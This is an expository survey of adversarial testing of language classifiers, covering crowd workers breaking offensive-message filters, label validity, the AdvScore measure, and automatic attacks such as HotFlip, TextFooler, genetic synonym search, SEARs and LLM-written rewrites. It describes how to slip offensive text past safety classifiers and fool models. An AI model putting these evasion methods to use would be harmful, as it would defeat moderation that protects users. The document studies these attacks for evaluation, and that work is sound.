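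Workers looked only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones that it flagged. The new training data therefore included many subtle insults but no blunt or angry messages that were acceptable, and the safe lines were all small talk. This matters in a chatbot because, as Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) note in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, the conversation suffers if the program treats too many safe messages as unsafe.

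### When the offence depends on earlier turns

A reply of "yes" can be harmless or cruel, depending on the question. To collect messages that are offensive in context, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. The reply had to fool both the original classifier and the final one, which judged single messages. The researchers collected another 3,000 breaks this way.

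Workers found this easier than the third round, scoring an average of 2.89 points out of five. They could hint at something offensive instead of stating it, and their messages were shorter, averaging 37 characters compared with 46. It is unclear how much easier the task was, because the paper also reports that 76.8 percent of these messages fooled both classifiers, which would give an average of about 4.7 points under the two-try rule. One of the two figures must be wrong or measure something else.

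The researchers then trained new classifiers with and without the earlier turns.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (averages word representations) | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, with the reply marked off from the earlier turns | 59.0 | 66.4 |

fastText did worse with the earlier turns, probably because averaging them with the reply drowned out the reply's own words. BERT improved, especially when the input showed where the reply began. Dinan and colleagues concluded that using context is critical.

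A BERT model given only the replies still scored 59.0, which suggests a more modest conclusion, since many of the replies must have been recognisable without the conversation. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly found that a classifier could often label natural language inference pairs without the premise. It is unclear from the scores here whether the model detected real offence in the replies or just differences between how the workers wrote and how people chat in ConvAI2.

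### One organisation in all three roles

In the security contest and FEVER 2.0, different people usually built and attacked each system, and many teams made no repairs. Dinan and colleagues built the classifier, paid people to break it and retrained it themselves, so they could run three complete cycles and add a comparison group. They described this as automating the format.

The researchers gave up some of a contest's safeguards. FEVER 2.0 reduced a breaker's score for faulty claims, but a worker in this study could earn a point for a message that other people would not find offensive. The workers attacked successive versions of one classifier, all with the same design and the same Wikipedia data. A contest with several builders would have shown whether the breaks fooled other designs, and whether another team could have repaired its system without so many extra false alarms. The same researchers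 defined offensiveness, chose the safe lines and set the test, and there was no rival team with a reason to dispute those choices.

Other groups could reuse the study's results, since ParlAI's project page provides the messages from each round, the trained classifiers, and a version of the conversation data without the earlier turns.

### Later classifiers on the same messages

The most recent scores found on these test sets come from Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*. They used PaLM 62B, a Google language model, either with up to 12 labelled examples in the prompt or with prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a short series of numbers to place before each input.

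| Classifier | Comparison group | Breaks | Replies in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best BERT classifier in 2019 | 88 | 67 | 66 |
| PaLM, examples in the prompt | 89 | 67 | 56 |
| PaLM, tuned on 80 examples | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| PaLM, tuned on 2,000 examples | 95 | 91 | 81 |

Given a handful of examples, PaLM only matched the 2019 classifier on the breaks, but tuning it on 2,000 examples closed most of the gap between its scores on the breaks and on ordinary insults. PaLM is several generations old, and I found no scores for current models on these messages.

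### People who were not recruited

The study shows that people with no special training can quickly learn to get offensive messages past a classifier that does well on the standard test. Someone who wants to insult a stranger could presumably do the same, and could try as many times as they like.

The study cannot show how often people do this, or what they write when they do. The workers were paid to invent insults with no real target, and a form prompted them to be subtle. Many people who abuse a chatbot may not bother to be subtle. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found people swear more at bots than at other people, and that suggests one in ten conversations with a bot may contain unprovoked abuse. Those messages might resemble the comparison group's more than the breaks.

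The 9-to-1 mix of safe and offensive messages was also a choice. On the comparison group's test, 77 percent of the messages flagged by the classifier trained on breaks were offensive. If only one message in a hundred were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 23 percent.

Even giving recruited workers a different task changed the results substantially. Xu and colleagues had workers talk to chatbots and try to provoke them into saying something offensive, and three other people checked the labels. A newer classifier trained on the 2019 messages scored 85.9 on the 2019 breaks but 60.7 on these conversations. Adding some of the new conversations to the training data raised its score on the conversations to 80.8. Most of that gain remained when the classifier was given only single messages, so missing context was not the main problem. The workers were not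 typical either, since those who chose to do more tasks were better at provoking the bots.

Models make other kinds of error on comments from people who were not recruited to write them. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderation models averaged an F1 of 92 on machine-written hate speech, but that the best of the established moderators scored 73 on a set of real tweets labelled for offensiveness. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that most human raters considered harmless, the model flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. These words made no difference on average in the chatbot conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected from recruited workers, so a test on those conversations alone could easily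 have missed the problem.

The 2019 workers wrote replies that looked innocent until one read the conversation, but context can also make a reply seem less toxic. When Yue and Vance compared two groups of raters on the same news replies, those who saw only the reply called 7.2 percent of them toxic, while those who also saw the comment it answered called 1.2 percent toxic.

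## Judging whether a break is legitimate

A break counts against a system if the label is right, competent people agree on it, the input belongs to the task, and someone can trace the failure to a particular change. If the label is wrong, the system may not have made an error. An error is real but hard to learn from when nobody can find its cause. The dialogue study did not require agreement on the label, since only the writer had to consider a message offensive for it to count as a break.

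### Wrong and doubtful labels

The 2017 contest scored systems against the breakers' own labels. Ettinger and colleagues found some of these labels questionable but did not list which ones. The organisers also collected labels from online workers, but only so that teams could check for large differences.

In one questionable break, Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State edited a sentence saying that a quirky fairy tale "could have been a family blockbuster", changing "could" to "should". They labelled the original negative and the edited version positive, and five of the six systems got the edited version wrong. But "should have been" can naturally mean either that a good film deserved a bigger audience or that the film-makers wasted a promising idea, and the five systems were right if it means the second.

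The Utrecht team judged each sentence by asking whether they would watch the film after reading the comment, and whether the comment was likely to come with a five-star rating. The two questions can have different answers. One of the team's edited sentences says that "horrible dialogue and abysmal acting" make a film funnier than expected. Some people would happily watch that film, but few would expect the reviewer to give it five stars.

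Staliūnaitė and Bonfil warned that some items had several plausible interpretations, and that a "neutral" option would not have solved this. They wrote that the phrase "staggering emotional pain" in one of their edited sentences could be used to admire a film or to ridicule it. They labelled the sentence positive, so the contest counted a break against two systems that answered "negative".

The effect of wrong labels depends on how good the system is. When every answer is either "positive" or "negative", one wrong label in a pair turns a break into a non-break, and the reverse. If a system truly breaks on a share b of the pairs, and a share m of the pairs has one wrong label, then

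measured break rate = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × m

If 10 percent of pairs have a wrong label, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's behaviour, a system that truly breaks on 75 percent of pairs will appear to break on 70 percent, and one that truly breaks on 5 percent will appear to break on 14 percent. Wrong labels therefore can't explain why the handwritten pairs of 2017 broke the systems nearly three quarters of the time, unless most of the labels were wrong. But for the system with the 5 percent rate, about two thirds of the recorded breaks would be the breakers' labelling mistakes.

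### When careful readers disagree

Even when the breaker is careful, some labels are doubtful because people understand the sentence differently. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) measured how common this is in natural language inference. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. For each pair, 50 online workers used a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

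If disagreement came only from carelessness, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20 percent of them the second model found another cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. When the models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the ratings that had been set aside better, so the clusters were not due to chance in who rated the pair. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

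Adding context increased disagreement. In a second experiment, workers compared two words, two sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it ruled out picnicking. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain some of the extra variance.

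The official labels also differed from the new ratings fairly often. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski split the slider into three equal parts, the majority of raters agreed with the official label on 79 percent of the SNLI pairs and 71 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. Part of the mismatch may come from converting a slider into three labels. But a BERT model trained on SNLI matched the official labels on 89 percent of the same SNLI pairs, presumably because it had learned the dataset's conventions, which the new raters did not know.

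Better instructions can remove some of this disagreement. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) groups ten types of cause under uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. Organisers can fix the guidelines, for instance by saying whether to assume that both sentences describe the same event. But they can't use guidelines to resolve uncertainty about meaning, such as whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics.

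A contest could exclude pairs on which people disagree, but that would also remove much of the irony and implied meaning that breakers want to test. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would rather have systems predict the distribution of human opinions. BERT's probabilities did not match that distribution. It gave almost all its probability to one answer on a pair that divided the raters, and spread its probability across answers on a pair where the raters agreed. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes that systems learn to detect ambiguous sentences. By either standard, a confident answer to an ambiguous sentence would be a fault even if it matched the label.

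### Sentences that few people would write

Ohio State's edit from "has not quite brought it off" to "has quite brought it off" has a reasonably clear label, but Mahler and colleagues concede that the edited sentence is "slightly degraded" and that people often judge it archaic or pretentious. Some of the team had heard such sentences from British speakers. A speaker would also stress "quite", which a written sentence doesn't show. The four systems that got it wrong may have failed to account for the missing "not", or their training data may not have included this use of "quite".

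Mahler and colleagues tried to make all of their sentences sound like real reviews but had no way to check whether they had succeeded. They suspected that unnatural sentences break systems more easily. If so, a high break rate would partly reflect how strange the sentences are.

There is a good case for counting such sentences anyway. A British reviewer might write this one, and a system that claims to handle English reviews should cope with it. Ordinary tests would seldom reveal the failure, so users might be the first to discover it. But a strange enough input can defeat any system. Jia and Liang added strings of ten unrelated words to the ends of passages and reduced reading systems' scores to almost nothing, but people don't ask questions about passages like that.

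I think whether a break is legitimate depends on what the system is for. People try to get past a filter for abusive messages, so handling deliberate misspellings and odd phrasing is part of its task. People rarely try to fool a program that summarises opinions in film reviews. A fair test of naturalness for that program would be to mix edited and original sentences and see whether readers can tell them apart.

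Programs can do a rougher check. For their experiment on context, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski made hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise, and discarded any that were much less predictable than the premise, as measured by a language model. This removes nonsense, but it would also tend to remove rare constructions that people use, which are often what a breaker wants to test.

A break is also hard to judge when the model fails because it lacks knowledge. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* told contributors that models should not fail merely because they had not yet learned the source material. By that rule, many of the novel clues in the 2018 quizbowl questions would not count, although recalling obscure facts is a large part of quizbowl.

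### Edits that change too much

Ohio State changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which broke all six systems. Because the edit was small, the pair shows clearly what caused the failures, as a minimal pair should. Other pairs were less informative because some breakers changed much more of the sentence.

Ettinger and colleagues contrast the Ohio State pair with one from Melbourne, which rearranged a sentence praising something as "meaty and muscular" to make it negative. Four systems broke on this pair. Three misjudged the original and got the edited version right, while the phrase-based CNN did the opposite. The rearrangement can't have caused the first three systems' errors, because they made them on the original sentence.

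Utrecht's handwritten pairs sometimes had the same fault. The pair that replaced "Shakespearean" with "EL James-ian" also replaced a comparison to Beckett or Dostoyevsky with one to "Paulo Coelho quotes", so a system that got the edited sentence right may have reacted to either change. The sentence about a film made funny by "horrible dialogue and abysmal acting" originally praised "sharp dialogue and detailed observations". The team wanted to test whether systems could tell when "funny" is an insult, but a system could get the new sentence right from "horrible" and "abysmal" alone.

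Ettinger and colleagues recommended defining minimal pairs more clearly and having outsiders review each submission. Even a perfect pair shows what the system mishandled but not whether a lack of training examples caused the error.

### Experts, votes and players

Checking only disputed labels, as the 2017 organisers proposed, would save work but bias the results. Builders have reason to dispute labels that count against their systems, and rival breakers have reason to dispute those that help a competitor. Nobody has much reason to dispute a wrong label that makes a system look better than it is, so corrections would mostly lower the break rates.

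*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test with 380 multiple-choice questions, avoided this by checking both its hardest and easiest questions. After 21 models had taken the test, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They removed two questions from scoring permanently and withheld 19 for revision, so more than half of the questions they reviewed had some fault.

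The largest recent expert review covers Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had to defeat several models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the question, answer and written solution for all 2,500 items. They accepted 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not settle whether they were valid. After correction, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong, so many of their apparent failures on those items were due to errors in the exam. However, the reviewers consulted model answers as supporting evidence, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards answers that models already tended to give.

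Crowd votes are cheaper, but a majority can be wrong or unstable. If 70 percent of readers take a sentence one way and 30 percent the other, a vote among three randomly chosen readers will go to the minority reading about 22 percent of the time. A larger vote would nearly always return the majority reading, but that wouldn't make the minority reading any less reasonable.

Crowd workers also have trouble with some constructions that linguists study. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) looked at phrases such as "began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity such as reading or writing. Workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine scenarios other than their own. The paper suggests letting them discuss their answers so they can hear each other's interpretations.

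In Humanity's First Exam, one question asked about an event that had never happened, and three of four people answered with a real treaty. The official answer was right, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Kelly and colleagues had a reviewer examine all 248 wrong human answers, and the reviewer blamed the question for only four of them. Yet a later audit removed nearly half of the question groups that had passed the human test. Some of the faults were in variants that people had never tried, but questions that most people answer correctly can evidently still have problems.

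The quizbowl researchers had people play the questions under match conditions, which checks difficulty and wording together because players complain when a question is unfair. A later Maryland project used this kind of play to filter questions. Five trivia writers produced 399 questions, and an editor and eight teams of players cut them to 182, looking for false premises, subjective clues and questions with several answers. One such question asked the colour of a flamingo's feathers, which can be white or pink depending on the bird's age.

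### Measuring the gap between people and models

The same project introduced AdvScore, a measure of whether a question is harder for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, based it on item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. The theory estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a sharpness γ for each question. The probability of a right answer is

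p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. If γ is large, p rises steeply with skill. If γ is near zero, skill makes almost no difference. This might happen with "What is a capital of Georgia?", because Atlanta and Tbilisi are both right and even an expert can't know which one the writer wanted.

The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the margin, the estimated probability that skilled people answer correctly minus the same probability for skilled models. The term δ measures how much the estimated probabilities vary among expert humans, and it lowers the score of questions that divide them. The term κ raises the score of questions that separate strong players from weak ones. It equals 1 − e^(−γ), since the integral in its definition works out to γ.

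Suppose skilled people have an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 50 percent chance, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9. The score is (0.3 / 1.1) × 1.9, or about 0.52. A negative score means the question is easier for models.

Sung, Gor and colleagues compared their collection, AdvQA, with three others, using answers from people and from ten models released up to 2024. Among the three, FM2 contains claims from a fact-checking game, and Bamboogle contains two-step questions such as "Who was the father of the father of psychoanalysis?"

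| Collection | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Quizbowl questions of Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The quizbowl questions scored highest when the comparison included only one model, from 2020, and their score fell sharply as newer models were added. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. A collection that once exposed a real weakness can therefore stop doing so even if its labels are correct.

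The comparison between collections is less reliable because different people answered each one. Trivia experts answered many of the AdvQA questions, while online workers answered Bamboogle's. Sung, Gor and colleagues define "skilled" as above average within each group, so a collection looks more adversarial if the people who answered its questions were stronger.

AdvScore is also weak at detecting ambiguity, which δ is meant to measure. If a question is so ambiguous that skill doesn't matter, every expert has about the same estimated probability of answering correctly, so δ is near zero. The score is still low, but only because the margin is also near zero. Even if half the experts were certain to be right and half certain to be wrong, δ would be 0.5, which would lower the score by only a third.

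One AdvQA question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The official answer is orange, although the sky has several colours. Sung, Gor and colleagues use the question to illustrate how AdvScore handles ambiguity. But the ambiguity penalty, δ, was 0.106, which lowered the score by about a tenth and left it positive at 0.188. The question had also stayed in the dataset after the editor and the players saw it.

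No one appears to have published AdvScore figures for 2026 models, but Kelly and colleagues made a simpler comparison for Humanity's First Exam. Across 19 kinds of question, those hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, which models often got wrong. The researchers had written every question to make a model fail, so only the order of the categories is meaningful.

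They also compared questions that all four people had solved with those that only three had. If unclear wording were causing the models' errors, the models should have done worse on the questions that one person had missed. Instead, the models got 93 percent of those questions right, compared with 89 percent of the questions that everyone had solved.

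## Human writers and automatic attacks compared

A program that alters sentences usually can't check whether the correct answer has changed, so most automatic attacks between 2017 and 2019 used edits meant to preserve the answer. Often the edits changed it anyway, or the sentence stopped making sense.

### Five automatic attacks

The crudest attack adds spelling mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, turned "noise" into "nosie" by swapping two letters, "nisoe" by shuffling the middle ones, and "noide" by hitting a neighbouring key. The program making these changes needs no access to the model because it never checks how the model reacts. They measured the damage with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. When they swapped two letters in every German word of four letters or more,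 the score of Nematus, a popular translation system, fell from 34.2 to 3.4.

HotFlip needs full access to the model, because it uses gradients. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated how much the model's error J would rise if letter b replaced letter a at a given position:

estimated rise = ∂J/∂b − ∂J/∂a

Each term is the slope of the error with respect to having that letter there. One forward and one backward run of the model give the slopes for every position and letter, so the program can rank all possible replacements without trying them. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto made a classifier relabel it from world news to science and technology, with 95 percent confidence. The method worked poorly on whole words. Under rules meant to preserve meaning, it produced only 41 adversarial examples, from 2 percent of the film-review sentences that a classifier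 had labeled correctly.

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to replace words with synonyms. The algorithm makes 60 versions of a text, each with a different replacement, then repeatedly combines the versions that come closest to fooling the model and replaces more words. In one film review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and replaced two other words, which changed the classifier's answer from negative to positive. The search needs the model's predictions and confidence scores but no knowledge of its design. It fooled a sentiment classifier on 97 percent of reviews.

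TextFooler, described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), needs the same access but works faster. It deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence changes. Then, starting with the most important words, it replaces each with one of up to 50 similar words until the label changes. In one review it replaced "dullest" with "neatest". By changing about 6 percent of the words in each review, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9 to 13.6 percent.

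The last attack finds rules that work on many inputs, using only the model's answers. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) translated sentences into other languages and back to get paraphrases, and kept the ones that changed the model's answer. A program then turned the differences between the original sentences and these paraphrases into search-and-replace rules, or SEARs. One rule adds a second question mark. The reading system BiDAF gave the length of the Rhine as "1,230 km" when the question ended in one question mark, and as "more than 1,050,000" when it ended in two. That rule turned 3 percent of BiDAF's correct answers into wrong ones.

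### Generated pairs in the 2017 contest

Two of the four sentiment breakers in the 2017 contest generated their pairs automatically. Li and colleagues, the Melbourne team, used reinforcement learning to train a program, through trial and error with rewards, to choose which words to remove from a sentence. The reward depended on how much the removals changed the error of the team's own sentence-based network, minus a penalty for each word removed. A second step replaced the chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, or with opposites that the network failed to detect.

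The team then filtered the results by hand, removing garbled sentences, pairs that had little effect on the network, and sentences with unclear sentiment, such as "I don't like this lovely movie". They also corrected small grammatical errors. Forty-two pairs remained from 521 source sentences.

The program's pairs broke the systems less often (51 percent) than the handwritten ones (73 and 75 percent). The program matched the human writers only against the network it had trained on (79 percent). Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to that network. Li and colleagues wrote that they couldn't really call the approach a success.

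The VTeX team trained a network to reproduce sentences from film reviews, according to the team's description in Ettinger and colleagues. The team then retrained one copy on positive sentences only, another on negative ones only, and a third on both. It hoped that the first two would shift new sentences towards the sentiment they were trained on. Half of the output sentences contained a placeholder for unknown words, and many of the others were unchanged. The team picked 100 by hand from the roughly 150 that had changed.

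These pairs broke the systems only 18 percent of the time. The method did not search for sentences that a classifier would get wrong, which probably explains much of the difference from Melbourne. Both programs needed people to select and check their output, but two programs built for one contest are weak evidence about automatic attacks in general.

### Damage and correctness in fact checking

Thorne and colleagues made a larger comparison in 2019, with six fact-checking systems. They altered existing FEVER claims in three ways. First, they wrote 61 rules by hand, based on common patterns in the training claims. One rule turns "X was directed by Y" into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y" and reverses the label. The second method used SEARs. The third replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, then translated the claim into another language and back.

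They checked about 100 claims from each set by hand to estimate the correctness rate, and scored each attack by its potency, as in FEVER 2.0.

| Attack | Average loss | Correctness rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| SEARs from all FEVER development claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| SEARs from a tenth of those claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
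| SEARs from film reviews | 47.4% | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| WordNet paraphrases | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The WordNet paraphrases did the most raw damage, but two thirds of them were faulty, so some of that damage did not reflect weaknesses in the systems. The program often chose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, or replaced a name with a pronoun, which removed the name a system needed to look up. SEARs often changed "a" to "the" or deleted "only", which can make a true claim false.

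All the paraphrasing attacks had lower potency than unaltered claims. The unaltered claims scored 43.5 percent because potency includes a system's ordinary errors.

The handwritten rules also produced occasional errors, such as changing "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" to "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". But they were part of the most potent attack, which combined human and automatic work. People decided how to change a claim and how the change affected its label, and a program applied their 61 rules to produce 21,348 claims. AddSent and HANS relied on much the same division of work.

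The comparison somewhat favours the handwritten rules, because Thorne and colleagues designed them for FEVER, whereas SEARs and paraphrasing are general methods that the team adapted to the task.

### The same task for people and programs

Ribeiro and colleagues gave online workers the same job as their paraphrasing program, on sentiment analysis and on answering questions about pictures. For each of 100 inputs per task, three workers each had ten attempts to fool the model without changing the meaning. Other workers judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

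People and the program did about equally well. People succeeded 34 percent of the time on the picture questions and 25 percent on sentiment, compared with 36 and 26 percent for the program. About a third of the time, one succeeded where the other failed. The program tended to make small edits, such as "men" to "males", while people rewrote more freely, for example changing "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?" Workers who chose among the program's five best suggestions did best, succeeding 45 percent of the time on the picture questions and 33 percent on sentiment.

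Programs were clearly better than people at finding general rules. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with training in machine learning or NLP to write up to ten search-and-replace rules per task. These experts' rules changed about 3 percent of the models' correct predictions. After the same experts had removed the bad rules from the program's list, the remaining ones changed 14 percent for questions about pictures and 11 percent for sentiment. A program can test every candidate rule on the whole dataset, while the experts had about 15 minutes per task. But the experts rejected more than half of the program's 20 rules for questions about pictures, including one that produced questions like "Where is the water bottles?"

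In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put people under the same restrictions as a synonym attack. After some practice tasks, 43 online workers tried to fool RoBERTa on 170 film reviews by replacing words, without adding or deleting any. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction, and workers saw the new prediction after every change. They had to keep the meaning and grammar intact and make at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

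TextFooler, the genetic search and two other programs, BAE and SememePSO, attacked the same reviews. BAE takes replacement words from BERT, and SememePSO chooses words that share basic units of meaning. Other workers then rated the sentiment of every resulting text. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts that the raters found exactly neutral.

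| Attacker | Fooled the model | Sentiment kept, among successes | Fooled it and kept the sentiment | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic search | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People did worst on this measure. One likely reason is that the easiest way to make a model call a bad review positive is to make the review more positive. When people succeeded, the raters' judgment moved by 1.15 points on average on a five-point scale, compared with less than half a point for each program. Experienced NLP researchers fooled the model even less often than the online workers did.

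However, keeping the sentiment of a whole review is an easy standard to meet. In this experiment, the change from "dullest" to "neatest" reversed the meaning of a sentence, but it counted as a valid success for TextFooler because the raters still gave the full review the lowest possible sentiment score. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) used a stricter test and found that judges were on average "not sure" whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. When the researchers tightened TextFooler's limits until judges agreed that the meaning was preserved, and blocked new grammatical errors, its success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of three datasets.

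Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues emphasised how few queries people needed, but the figure of 11 excludes the queries used to compute the highlights. Computing them takes about one query per word, and reviews in this collection average 215 words. Counting the queries for even one set of highlights would bring the human figure close to BAE's 293.

People and programs also chose different words. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) compared the adversarial examples that kept the original text's sentiment. TextFooler's replacements were typically about 12 times rarer in the model's training data than the words they replaced, while people's were less than twice as rare. For example, an attack might replace "annoying" with "galling". People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of every program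 except the genetic search. The programs' success may therefore partly reflect the model's weakness on rare words rather than on familiar ones.

### Volume or variety

An automatic attack can produce thousands of inputs, and anyone can rerun it on later models. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, lists every setting of the genetic search, including the 60 versions per round and the 20 percent limit on words changed. Alzantot and colleagues needed about 44 seconds per success on one graphics processor. The workers in the 2021 experiment spent an average of 28 minutes per review, partly because the experiment required 15 rounds. That comes to more than an hour and a half for each success that kept the sentiment.

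The automatic attacks mostly find one type of failure, though. A synonym or a paraphrase should not change the right answer, so these attacks can't expose a model that misses an edit that does change it. Most of the successful breaks in 2017 exposed that failure. No synonym program would produce "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation", because the edit reverses the right answer. In the fact-checking comparison, the rules that negated a claim also lowered accuracy more than the rules that only reworded it, for all but one system.

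Errors generated by a program may also be a poor substitute for the errors people make. Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's editing history. After they trained a simple French translation system on artificial keyboard typos, its score on such typos rose from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on real misspellings rose only from 12.6 to 13.2.

Human breakers can also explain what they were testing. In the sample that Ettinger and colleagues published, the pairs from Utrecht and Ohio State include a reason, such as "comparative", but those from Melbourne and VTeX do not. An automatic search can record which word it changed, but someone still has to work out why the change mattered.

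Whether people or programs produce valid inputs more often depends on the task. In fact checking, handwritten rules were correct far more often than automatic paraphrases. But when workers could only replace words, they changed the sentiment more often than programs did. The word-replacement task kept people from doing most of what they are good at, such as restructuring a sentence or choosing a new right answer. It also rewarded them for fooling the model before anyone had checked the result.

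### Test inputs written by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole passage fluently, which the attacks of 2017 to 2019 could not do. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024. The target was a classifier that separates true personal stories from invented ones with 78 percent accuracy. People and the model received the same instructions and had up to ten attempts to change the classifier's answer by rewriting a story without changing its meaning.

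| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama was much better at making invented stories look true than at making true stories look invented, where it was almost useless. An analysis of the wording suggested that it made the same general changes whatever the task, and that these changes made any story look truer. People adapted their edits to the goal. A breaker team relying on Llama alone would have found many of the classifier's errors on invented stories but hardly any on true ones.

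Contrary to the usual criticism of automatic attacks, the language model preserved meaning better than the human writers did. Readers judged whether each rewrite plausibly followed from a three-sentence summary of the story. Pfründer and colleagues discarded 70 of the 293 human rewrites for straying too far, but none of Llama's. They excluded 52 of Llama's 330 attempts because the text was too short. The check was loose, since a rewrite can fit the summary and still change many details.

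Other results are less encouraging about validity. For instance, many of GPT-4o's successful alterations of mathematics problems changed their meaning. Some researchers now try to detect such changes automatically. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which language models rewrite the parts of an input that most affect the target model's answer, and an automatic step checks that the meaning has not changed.

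Recent projects often restrict how the model may change an input so that it is easier to tell why the input caused a failure. *AdversaBench* (2026) does this with a fixed list of changes. The 2017 organisers asked for minimal pairs for the same reason.

Automatic judges can also overcount a model's failures. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) ran altered safety-test prompts on two commercial models. Automatic judges flagged 312 apparent failures, and people confirmed 19 of them.
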